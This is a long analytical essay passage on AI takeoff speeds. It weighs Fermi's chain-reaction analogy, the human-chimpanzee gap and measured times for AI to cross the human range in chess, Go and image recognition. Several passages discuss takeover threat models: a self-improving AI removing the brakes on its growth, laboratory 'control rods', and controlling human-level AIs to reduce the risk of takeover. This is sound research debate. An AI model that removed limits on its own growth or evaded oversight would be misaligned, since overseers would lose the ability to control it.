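Fermi's team also had time to react because some neutrons from uranium fission emerge after a delay. Most emerge as soon as an atom splits. A generation of these prompt neutrons lasts about 50 millionths of a second, according to the *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, a training text for reactor operators. With only prompt neutrons and k = 1.0006, the reaction would double about every 0.06 seconds.

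But in uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most readily, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons come later, from the decay of the fragments. These delayed neutrons have an average generation time of about 12.5 seconds, which raises the overall average to about 0.08 seconds, some 1,600 times the figure for prompt neutrons alone. Doubling at k = 1.0006 then takes about a minute and a half, between Fermi's figure and Yudkowsky's.

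The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. Once k exceeds 1 by more than their share, at about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth without them, and the pile is "prompt critical". In an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency with k = 1.012, in which delayed neutrons play no part, the reaction grows sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500-million-fold in a tenth. The U.S. Department of Energy handbook notes that the rate of growth still changes in a regular way as k passes this threshold, although it changes by an enormous amount over a small range of k.

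The range that allows a gradual rise therefore runs from 1 to about 1.0065, and the 57th layer took Fermi's pile less than a tenth of the way across it. If the team had added that layer without measuring and left the rods out, power would have climbed steadily until somebody noticed, with no immediate explosion. The first run stopped at about half a watt. Ten days later the team went up to 200 watts and no further, because of the radiation reaching people in and around the building. At one doubling every two minutes, power would take about 17 minutes to rise from half a watt to 200 watts. That is dangerous in an unattended pile, but it leaves an attentive crew plenty of time to push in a rod.

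### Hitting a narrow range on purpose

A value of k picked at random between 0.9 and 1.1 would fall in the gradual range about 3 percent of the time. Yet operators move k into that range whenever they raise a reactor's power, and then hold it at 1. According to the U.S. Department of Energy handbook, in normal operation they never let the excess over 1 come near the delayed neutrons' share.

This is a serious problem for the narrow-range claim as Yudkowsky stated it. He used the comparison of an asteroid, which is unlikely to pass through a keyhole because the keyhole is narrow and nobody is steering the asteroid. If people can measure where they are and correct their course, the width of the target matters much less than the quality of their instruments and controls.

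Fermi's controls were very good. Other physicists had measured the delayed neutrons by May 1942, more than six months before the pile ran, because, as Smyth explains, control would depend on them. With the control rod one centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took hours to change much, so an operator could hold the power steady by moving the rod a centimetre or two now and then. For the first run, the pile also had an automatic safety rod and a weighted emergency rod held by a rope, and a physicist stood ready to cut the rope with an axe. Three more men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution in case the rods failed. The automatic rod shut the pile down before lunch, while it was still below critical, because somebody had set its trigger too low.

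Later designers built some of the control into the reactor. In most water-cooled reactors, they choose the proportions of water and fuel so that k falls as the water heats up and expands, which slows any rise in power. With too much water for the fuel, the same heating would raise k, and power and temperature would drive each other upward. Yudkowsky had asked Goetz why an AI would not remove any brake on its growth. The brake in a reactor lasts because the chain reaction cannot redesign the reactor, whereas a self-improving AI might be able to redesign itself.

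Being able to keep a chain reaction slow doesn't guarantee that people will choose to. Operators of some research reactors deliberately make them prompt critical for a brief pulse, using fuel designed to survive it. The Chicago pile was a step towards an atomic bomb, whose designers want the reaction to run away as fast as possible.

### What would play the part of k for AI

Yudkowsky called the analogy with AI inexact and left it to the reader to draw. He named one important difference, which is that neutrons split uranium atoms in the same way every time, whereas the same improvement to a line of code can't be made twice. Because discoveries differ from one another and have no common unit, he did not expect an AI to grow at a smooth, calculable rate. He thought one might still ask, looking at the process as a whole, how many further improvements the average improvement leads to.

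The next day he applied this to an optimizing compiler that makes itself 20 percent faster. It uses the time saved to find a further 4 percent, then 0.8 percent, and levels off at a total gain of 25 percent. These gains follow the formula for a pile below critical, with k = 0.2.

A laboratory could in principle use the same formula to look for a threshold. Suppose each improvement leads, through better AI tools, to k more improvements of equal size. Research then runs 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would with people alone, so k is 0.5 if AI doubles the speed of research and 0.9 if it makes research ten times as fast. Plotting the inverse of the speed-up for each successive generation of models would give a graph similar to Fermi's.

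Numbers worth plotting are hard to get. Improvements differ in size, and later ones may be harder to find, which would lower k as the work went on. Measuring the speed-up also requires a baseline for how fast people would have gone without AI. Fermi had a baseline because he knew how the foil's activity would grow with the pile's radius if the material only just replaced its neutrons.

The count also takes longer to settle the closer a pile is to critical, so the start-up procedures for many reactors include a wait after each step. An operator who reads the count too soon will underestimate k, which is dangerous because the critical point will come sooner than expected. A laboratory that measures the benefits of a new AI tool after a month will make the same mistake if those benefits take a year to show up in research.

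Readers of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* disagreed about whom the story favoured. One thought it favoured Hanson, who, like Fermi, had a model and a definite forecast, while Yudkowsky resembled a bystander warning Fermi that something unexpected might happen. Another replied that Fermi had described a precise mechanism and confirmed its predictions by experiment, whereas Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events. This reader added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical or physical model either, so the story only made a change of regime plausible. That seems right, since in 2008 neither man had a theory of AI research that a laboratory could have used to decide what to measure.

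*Why AI may not foom* doubts that the comparison fits at all. The pile's neutron count doubled in minutes because of how long neutron generations last, which is no guide to how long an AI would take. The essay also doubts that thinking consists of insights that either die out or multiply, since an AI without an insight into a problem could keep making progress through a slower, more exhaustive search. The objection about time is sound, but the one about insight is weaker, because the pile also had a steady source of new neutrons that did not depend on the chain reaction. The pile still had a threshold at k = 1, even though this source kept the neutron count above zero when k was lower.

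Laboratories have something like control rods. They can give their models less computing time for research, or have people approve each change before it takes effect. Whether that would be quick enough depends on how long a round of AI improvement takes, just as Fermi's control depended on the delayed neutrons. The incentives are different, though. Fermi's team was also in a race, because its members feared that Germany would get there first, but they were standing next to the pile and would have been the first hurt if it ran away. A laboratory whose research is speeding up has commercial reasons not to slow it down, and doing so would not slow its competitors.

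## Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's other main example of a threshold comes from evolution. In "Hard Takeoff" he wrote that natural selection worked on the ancestors of humans at a roughly constant strength, and that their brains grew about fivefold in five million years. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, and the two species share about 95 percent of their DNA. Yet only humans build reactors, and their tools became much more sophisticated quite suddenly, within the last few tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky took this as a hint of a threshold in general intelligence, like that of "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

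Yudkowsky called the comparison only a light suggestion. Several million years is long enough for a lot of complex adaptation, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees might come from a cascade of changes rather than one final part. The gear analogy can't be literal either, because evolution doesn't build machines that are useless until the last piece is in place. If a few late changes made the difference, proponents need to identify them. Yudkowsky suggested that the brain had begun to model or control itself, or that people had become more curious. If the cause was curiosity, he did not expect AI to show the same jump, since the brainpower would have been there earlier and gone unused. He also granted that the argument might not apply to machines that people design.

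Writers on AI have since used the case in two ways. Some take it as evidence that general intelligence has a threshold that AI could also cross, which is a reason to expect a jump in ability during takeoff. Some, including a few of the same writers, take it as evidence that such advances are hard to foresee, because nobody watching apes would have expected one of their relatives to reach the Moon. This second claim is a version of the limited-record claim, and it could hold even if AI never makes such a jump.

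### How the brain changed

The earliest members of the human line had brains of about 350 millilitres, and by the late Stone Age the average was about 1,500, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023). Over those seven million years, brain size doubled every 3.3 million years on average, which is growth of about five parts in a million per generation. If there was a jump, it was therefore in what the brains could do, not in their size.

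Researchers disagree about how steadily hominin brains grew. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 fossil skulls and found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead describes frequent periods without growth. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) dates the start of the steep growth to about 2.5 million years ago, with the first members of the genus *Homo*. Before that, the ape-like australopithecines had brains of the usual size for primates with their body size.

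Püschel and colleagues doubt that a single constant pressure drove the growth in brain size. Their results are consistent with a feedback loop in which larger brains supported more culture, technology or language, which made even larger brains useful. This weakens Yudkowsky's premise that the change in ability came from a steady process reaching a threshold, because selection for intelligence may have grown stronger as culture developed.

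The anatomical premise is better supported. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports few differences in kind between human brains and those of other primates, which even have the areas that people use for language. The differences in quantity are large. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, and each neuron has about four times as many dendritic spines, the small swellings where it receives signals, which gives about eight times as many connections. The growth was also uneven. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), Broca's area, which is important for speech, is six times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the primary areas for vision, touch and movement are about the same size.

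Brain size alone can't explain the gap. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten summary of the debate, notes that the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with much less impressive results. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was in the brain's algorithms. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an australopithecine brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner.

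Yudkowsky concluded from the growth in brain size that larger brains and better thinking must both have kept bringing benefits. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation makes a brain more efficient, evolution can lead either to a smaller brain with the same abilities, which uses less energy, or to a larger brain. If the benefits of extra thinking had diminished sharply, brains would have shrunk as their algorithms improved, but they grew. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is almost no evidence of how large the benefits were.

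*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a good reason to doubt that a modest increase in computing power could produce a leap in AI. If extra hardware were cheap and reliably brought outsized gains, developers would buy it early and would already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reached any given level. A leap would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly, for example through a new algorithm that made much better use of existing computers.

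### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano replied that apes were never under much selection pressure to improve the abilities that make humans powerful, because a chimpanzee's life depends little on designing technology, doing science or building up shared knowledge. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could therefore have gone unselected. Evolution doesn't select traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if the group gains a lot. Once these abilities began to help individuals survive and reproduce, evolution could improve them quickly.

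The general principle is that a process makes gradual progress on whatever it selects for, while everything else can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise gradually, which fits his wider view that AI will help with research a little before it helps a lot. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one sooner.

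AI Impacts gives the same reply and extends it. Evolution selected for the short-term ability to prosper, physically and socially, and it is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. Selecting for humanlike achievements instead could probably have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse at everything. There was no evolutionary pressure to produce this useful precursor, but an AI company would have reason to build one.

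Yudkowsky replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that generality should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim for it, and that AI might well become general while still weaker than a human. But he argued that evolution shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be capable of building nuclear reactors, although evolution had not selected humans for that either. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change to an apelike brain must have made it capable in a great many fields at once. AI developers might come across a similar change, and Yudkowsky thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default and explaining away the exceptions.

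The human brain proves that such a design is possible. Christiano's argument depends on how well the designs just short of it would have worked if someone had optimized them for the same tasks, which the brain's existence doesn't show. Yudkowsky's answer leaves open whether AI developers would find a series of increasingly useful systems on the way to it.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on Christiano's argument, instead disputes its assumption that developers won't make oversights like evolution's. AI researchers, for example, neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Developers also don't design a modern AI system in detail. They train it on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the resulting skills carry over to other tasks. If they can't specify the ability they want, training may miss it, as evolution did.

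The essay gives only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs, and a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. A commenter thought the second figure was too low, because humans could hardly have evolved without such changes, and that the real issue was whether AI developers would fail to find the equivalent ones. Developers search for these changes much harder than evolution did, so they are less likely to miss them for long, though they still could.

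### Language and culture

Another reply attributes most of the human advantage to what people learn from each other. Psychologists who gave chimpanzees and young children the same tests found them fairly close on working memory and on understanding simple physical systems, but the children were far better at learning by imitation. The largest growth in human power also came after the brain had stopped growing. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* notes that human brains have shrunk somewhat since the late Stone Age. People invented farming, writing and science during that time.

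Culture could produce a threshold without any sudden change in the brain. If each person who knows a skill teaches it to one other, and 90 percent of attempts succeed, the skill will pass through ten people on average before somebody fails to learn it. At 95 percent, it will pass through twenty. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* takes this example from work by the biologists Lewis and Laland. The average is given by the same formula as for the reactor, 1/(1 − k), with k now the chance of a successful copy. If people teach more than one learner each, a skill can keep spreading once the average holder successfully passes it on to more than one person. A slight improvement in imitation could therefore turn a species that loses most of its inventions into one that accumulates them.

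Experiments with people support parts of this account. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reviews studies in which participants made things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets and passed their methods along a chain. Designs were more likely to improve from one "generation" to the next when people could teach or talk, and when groups were larger or partly connected. Some designs improved even though the participants did not understand why they worked, so knowledge can evidently accumulate without every individual being brilliant.

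Other animals have some culture too. Japanese macaques have washed sweet potatoes since 1953 and changed their technique over the following decades, which some researchers regard as a simple form of cumulative culture, according to *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* (2026). *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways to innovation* (2025) identifies the main differences from humans as how accurately animals copy and how often they invent and spread new behaviour. This looks more like existing abilities passing a critical threshold than like an entirely new ability appearing.

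Nobody knows which change came first. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that human genes have evolved for about ten thousand generations in a world that culture had already altered. Children's great capacity to absorb knowledge, for instance, may be a result of cumulative culture rather than its original cause.

If culture was the threshold, AI has already benefited from it. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing from the start of training, whereas an ape that evolved a talent for language would have had nobody to talk to. Even *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that for this reason language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, but it suggests that something else might, such as better long-term memory.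 That is possible, but it is a new hypothesis about AI, and the history of apes gives it little support.

Yudkowsky had set out the cultural objection at length in 2013. He doubted that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, so individual intelligence must matter as well. He also questioned the assumption that humans are almost all the way across the threshold of communication. People pass on knowledge slowly, in words, while AIs could copy complete skills and run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He suggested that humans might be only 1 percent of the way across, with most of the gains still to come.

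Yudkowsky also gave the counterargument that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect. He replied that the printing press, which only improved an existing way of sharing knowledge, seemed to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. He was "extremely skeptical" that every large threshold lay in the past. His examples make further large gains from better communication plausible, but they don't show that those gains would be sudden.

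Christiano persuaded Alexander not to give the comparison with chimpanzees much weight. That seems right when the comparison is used to argue that AI will cross a threshold. It shows that small changes in a brain can have enormous consequences, but the best-supported explanations of the gap between humans and chimpanzees involve a shift in what evolution selected for and the beginning of cumulative culture. Neither has a close counterpart in AI development.

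### Watching the apes

The claim about foresight holds up better because it doesn't depend on why humans pulled ahead. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from the same online supplement, argues that an observer could not have told from the brains alone where the line lay between a society that would stay in the trees and one that would walk on the Moon. If the cause was culture, an observer who recorded only brain size would have been even less likely to see it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that probably no one would have predicted large benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

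An observer who watched behaviour would have had more evidence. Our ancestors made stone tools and used fire long before they farmed, and *Homo erectus* spread across most of the Old World. But these signs came late in evolutionary terms. Alexander maps the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common onto the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees correspond to about a year, and the 2.5 million years since the brain began its steep growth to about four months. He calls the comparison very forced, since nothing suggests that AI and evolution follow the same timeline.

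Better measurements would have helped more than a longer record. Someone who tracked how accurately apes copied each other, and how many skills each generation lost, might have noticed that one lineage was approaching the point where knowledge would start to accumulate, much as Fermi saw his pile approaching criticality. But Fermi knew from theory to count neutrons, while an observer of apes would have had no reason to count copied skills. AI developers have the human example to learn from, though they still can't say which of its features made the difference.

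## How long AI stayed within the human range in chess, Go and image recognition

The keyhole argument also has a version about ability. On any task, the human range runs from a beginner to the best person alive. Yudkowsky thinks this range is a very small part of the scale of possible ability, so an improving AI should cross it quickly, and people should seldom meet an AI about as good as they are. If this holds for AI research, AI would soon go from being a weak assistant to being better than any researcher.

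Scott Alexander's earlier Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains the intuition that AI would pass through the human range quickly. In neurons, brain structure or evolutionary work, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people tend to picture all four at roughly equal intervals. An AI that needed ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might then pass the average person one day and Einstein the next. Alexander found this convincing until he saw data on how quickly programs had improved at particular tasks.

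The time an AI spends in the human range equals the width of the range divided by the pace of progress. Comparing brains gives at best an idea of the width, and only if a small difference between brains also takes engineers little work to close.

### AlphaGo's matches

Go was the case that seemed to support Yudkowsky. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), a LessWrong thread about the result, mentions the next match, against the far stronger Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo won that match 4–1.

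During the second match, Yudkowsky (2016) called human-level competence "a small and undistinguished region in possibility-space" in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He wrote that the time when AIs were about as good as the best human players "was a week in late January". Early in the first game, he had tweeted that a score of three games to two, either way, would surprise him most. He thought it improbable that the program would have made exactly enough progress for an even match, because DeepMind had fixed the date in advance instead of waiting until the program was barely good enough.

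*Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* lists the passage as possibly relevant to the keyhole argument. The passage's reasoning, like Yudkowsky's comparison with temperature, works only for a random pick, and nobody picked the opponent at random. A company that has just beaten the European champion will look for a stronger player it has some hope of beating, so a close match is more likely than it would be by chance.

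The score itself is weak evidence. The players completed all five games even though AlphaGo had won the match after three. If two equal players play five independent games, one will win at least four 37.5 percent of the time. AlphaGo would win 4–1 about 16 percent of the time if it and its opponent were equal, 41 percent if its chance of winning each game were 80 percent, and 5 percent if that chance were 99 percent. So the result suggests AlphaGo was clearly better, but it fits an even match better than it fits an overwhelming advantage.

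Yudkowsky wrote most of his post after the second game, when he suspected that Lee was far outclassed. AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so a position could look balanced to human experts while Lee's chances steadily shrank. After AlphaGo made some strange moves and lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated the post. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the period when a machine is partly superhuman but has flaws that a person can learn to exploit, and said that this window might generally be wider than he had thought.

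Even by his own dates, parity lasted a week only if it is defined strictly. Winning 80 percent of games corresponds to a lead of about 240 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. If AlphaGo was level with the best players in late January and had that lead by the second week of March, it was improving by about 40 points a week. It would then have gone from winning 36 percent of its games against them to winning 64 percent in about five weeks, which is still very fast.

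It is less clear how far AlphaGo departed from earlier progress. Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. By one estimate, programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012. One of those stones came from more computing power during play. The gain was close to the old pace, and it left AlphaGo one or two stones below the best human. AlphaGo made up that difference in five months, instead of the one or two years it would have taken at the old pace, with the help of far more computing power than earlier projects had used.

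Yudkowsky attributed this speed to a big insight that DeepMind could apply on a lot of existing hardware. He expected AI to spend even less time near human level as more computing power became available for each new insight. AlphaGo did not improve its own design, so he regarded it as an example of rapid progress before any recursive self-improvement. He later wrote that he would not have predicted it, because events had gone further than his own position in the debate with Hanson.

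### Measured crossing times

AI Impacts has since estimated when programs entered and left the human range in several tasks. The table lists the cases in which the starting point is roughly beginner level.

| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | About 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: six draws with the world champion | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957: rating of about 800 | 2006: first rating above any human's | 49 |
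| Go | Before 1987: better than a beginner | 2017: win over the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998: can beat a new player | 2018: win over a strong professional | About 20 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 2012: fewer errors than an untrained person | 2015: fewer errors than a trained person | 3 |

Chess has the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 1957 computer rating from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was stronger overall. Rybka became the first machine rated above any human in 2006, with a rating of 2902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851.

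These figures imply that chess programs gained an average of 43 points a year while crossing the human range. After leaving it, they gained an average of 47 points a year, reaching a best rating of 3558 by July 2020. The ratings come from different lists and the early ones are rough, but they show no sign of a sharp acceleration once programs had passed the best humans. Rybka's lead of 51 points would have given it an expected score of about 57 percent against Kasparov. At the later pace, it takes more than eight years to gain a lead of 400 points, which means an expected score of 91 percent.

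A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested a reason for this steadiness. Early chess programs examined every sequence of moves up to a certain length. Each additional move multiplies the number of sequences, so exponential growth in computing power let programs look only a roughly constant number of moves further ahead every few years. AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering, so it wasted much less computing power. If the commenter is right, chess programs crossed the human range slowly because they ran one kind of algorithm on steadily improving hardware, and their progress may be a poor guide to programs that work differently.

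The end points for the other games are less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses the match in which the program Chinook became champion because Marion Tinsley, whom it never beat, had to withdraw with cancer after six draws. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses AlphaGo's win in May 2017 over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. A version announced that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, infers that the new version would be better than Ke Jie even if the old one could beat him only slightly more than 11 percent of the time. This assumes that an advantage against another program also holds against people, but AlphaGo's lead was large enough by then that the date hardly depends on this assumption.

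In the video game StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018. Korzekwa (2020) treats this as a high professional standard, since one of them, MaNa, had apparently finished 13th in that year's world championship series. According to Scientific American, critics thought the matches unfair. Professionals make more than 300 actions a minute, and Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less favourably with people if it is not allowed to give commands faster than they can. The crossing of the human range may therefore have ended somewhat later than the table shows.

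AI crossed the human range fastest by far in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, programs get five guesses at the object in a picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts a beginner's error rate at 19 percent, the median for five people asked to try the task. The best program had an error rate of 28.2 percent in 2010 and 15.3 percent in 2012. In 2015 another reached 4.5 percent, slightly better than the 5.1 percent achieved by the more accurate of two people who had practised on a few hundred images.

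This range is narrow partly because hardly anyone practises the task. Chess has professionals who have studied since childhood, while the best human in the ImageNet comparison was a researcher with some training. If thousands of people had made a career of sorting these pictures, the top of the range would probably be higher and programs would have needed longer to reach it. The crossing time also includes a jump in 2012, when deep learning arrived. Apart from that jump, srconstantin (2017) found in *performance trends in ai* that progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear when measured by the logarithm of the error rate. This corrected the post's initial claim that progress was slowing, which had overlooked that accuracy can't rise above 100 percent.

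### Starting from a professional

Yudkowsky was writing about the best Go players, while these estimates start from beginners. Starting higher shortens most of the crossings considerably.

| Task | From a beginner | From a professional or expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49 years | 9 years, from Deep Blue's win in 1997 |
| Go | Over 30 years | Under 2 years, from the win over Fan Hui |
| Image recognition | 3 years | About 1 year, from a program with 6.8 percent errors in 2014 |
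| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | No estimate | 20 years, from just below expert level in 1996 |

At the same pace, a smaller part of the range takes less time to cross. At 43 points a year, chess programs would have covered the last 100 points below the best human in a little over two years. A short crossing therefore supports Yudkowsky's argument only if the late starting point doesn't fully explain it. That is true of Go, where progress accelerated just below the top, but not of chess.

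In diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, by contrast, a program close to expert level was not necessarily about to pass it. Doctors diagnose this disease, which can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares programs on the share of diseased eyes they detect and the share of healthy eyes they correctly clear. Individual specialists averaged 82 percent on the first measure and 95 percent on the second. A program scored 88.4 and 83.5 percent in 1996, and Google's program reached 97.5 and 93.4 percent in 2016, on a par with eight specialists in the same comparison. Johnson describes this as about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart. In that time several teams improved one figure at the expense of the other.

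### Why the range might be wide

Alexander considers several ways to reconcile the long time AI spent within the human range with the similarity of human brains. The first comes from Grace, who points out that every generation acquires harmful mutations, which can produce large differences in ability between people with the same basic brain design. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but an engineer can't learn from that how hard the machine would be to improve. The gap between an average person and Einstein may therefore be a poor measure of the engineering needed to cross it. Alexander thinks this still doesn't explain the much larger gap between mice and people.

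Another possibility is that brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander compares the player to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She builds a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. If brains are like this, the worst players would be close to the lowest possible standard, and the best would have found a way to use more of the brain's power. But driving uses abilities that evolution did shape, such as recognizing objects and judging movement, and in 2017 Alexander's impression was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

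Driving also combines many skills. A self-driving car may react faster than any person but handle icy roads badly, so its average ability falls within the human range while few of its individual skills do. AI could therefore take a long time to cross the human range on a broad task, even if it crosses quickly on each skill, because it reaches that range at different times for different skills. Alexander agreed that this happens but was surprised that the average falls within the human range so often.

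Alexander's last suggestion is that people differ so much from other animals that even the variation among people is large by comparison. In that case, steady progress would take a long time to cross the human range in science or politics, as it did in chess. But he also worried that if evolution could increase intelligence so much in so short a time, intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

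A commenter gave a simpler explanation for the data. People organize contests between humans and computers only where both sides have a chance, so there are none for tasks like compiling spreadsheets. Arithmetic, where machines went from useless to unbeatable with little in between, is not among AI Impacts' cases. I think this is the best reason not to treat the table as typical of all tasks, though it doesn't show that AI generally crosses the human range quickly. The cases show that long crossings are common in demanding games that people have studied for centuries.

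### The argument over "The Problem"

In 2025 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, repeated the claim in stronger form in *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger of AI. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Yudkowsky was one of the reviewers. Near its beginning, *The Problem* gives a fairly careful version of the claim, that AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and in predicting protein structure. It says that in Go, AIs went within a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. The Go claim is right if one counts matches, since Lee won a game but not the match.

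Later the essay uses a different starting point, saying that AI vastly outstrips every human at a task "as soon as" it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". It calls this pattern almost too common to mention and says it would be very strange if science and engineering were exceptions.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected in the comments when the essay appeared on LessWrong. He thought the sentence was false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, writing essays, programming, recognizing a dog in a picture and buying things online. Defining the task as beating one of the top thousand professionals could make the sentence mostly true of Go, but he called that a cherry-picked definition of playing Go "at all". He assumed that "very soon afterwards" did not mean within ten years.

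A commenter who defended the essay's main point conceded that the sentence was "decidedly hyperbolic". The commenter's dates mostly support Greenblatt, with AI staying within the human range for about 40 years in chess (from the mid-1960s), about eight in Go (from programs of 2009 to AlphaGo Zero) and about five in recognizing dogs (2012 to 2017). The commenter also said that AI had been comparable with people in essays and programming since about 2020.

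The defence was that the essay's preceding sentence is about narrow domains. Suppose a company needs to detect dogs with an error rate below 10 percent, and skilled people manage about 5 percent. The program that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 can't do this job. One from 2014 or 2015 can, and it is immediately faster and cheaper than a person and never gets tired. Similarly, Go programs went abruptly from too weak to train against to better training partners than any human.

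Defining a task by a minimum standard makes any success look sudden, because the program meets the standard at one moment, even though its accuracy may have improved gradually. But the defence is correct that equal accuracy doesn't mean equal usefulness. According to a commenter on Alexander's essay, early versions of AlphaGo used 1,200 processors and 170 graphics chips, while the version that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine. If a laboratory could cheaply run thousands of copies of an AI that only matched a good researcher, the effect could be large enough to matter for takeoff, even while the AI's skill stayed within the human range.

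MIRI's essay also cites AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any person. Those three days were a single training run, using an algorithm that people had taken decades to find, whereas the crossing times in the table include the search for the algorithm. Training time and crossing time both matter for forecasting takeoff. A new model could pass through the whole human range during training, before anyone uses it, but the model it replaces might already have been almost as good.

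### Mathematics, programming and the years in between

The tasks in dispute are mostly broader than Go. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42 in July 2024, one point short of gold. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model and an OpenAI model each scored 35, exactly enough for gold. A little over a tenth of the contestants did at least as well, and a few got full marks. AI had therefore spent at least a year among the best school students without outscoring all of them. In programming and similar work, Greenblatt described models in 2025 as "marching through the human regime", from five-minute tasks to 90-minute projects in two years.

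Such a crossing is fast compared with chess, but it gives people time to notice and respond. The essay's defender suggested saying, more mildly, that people usually can no longer compete within a few years after AI becomes competitive with professionals. Greenblatt found this reasonable. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, replied that this change would substantially complicate the essay's case that AI will take over.

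Shlegeris argued that if AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before much stronger ones, the importance of AI will be far more obvious by the time the stronger ones arrive. Researchers can also study the human-level systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, use them to work on making later systems safe, and have them guard against AIs that nobody trusts. The human-level systems may be dangerous too, but people can probably control them. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent, and thought that a three-year gap between human-level and much stronger systems would make a takeover about three times less likely.

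The essay's defenders doubted that a few years would help so much. One thought that people who planned to use those years were too confident about what they would look like, and that their hopes might all fail for the same reasons. Another compared AI to a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down the city. Whether it matures in a day or a decade, its keepers have to learn how to control the adult from a weaker animal, and they may not survive their first mistake with the adult.

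Shlegeris had a narrower complaint, which the dragon analogy doesn't address. An argument that a gradual crossing would end just as badly has to include the gradual crossing and explain why the extra years would not be enough. MIRI's essay says there will be "little time to iterate" on weaker systems. The crossing times for chess, Go and medical diagnosis don't support that as a general rule, but it could still be true in a field where progress speeds up near the top of the human range, as it did in Go. AI research could be such a field, because systems approaching the top of the range would be doing some of the research.

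## AI that helps with research a little before it helps a lot

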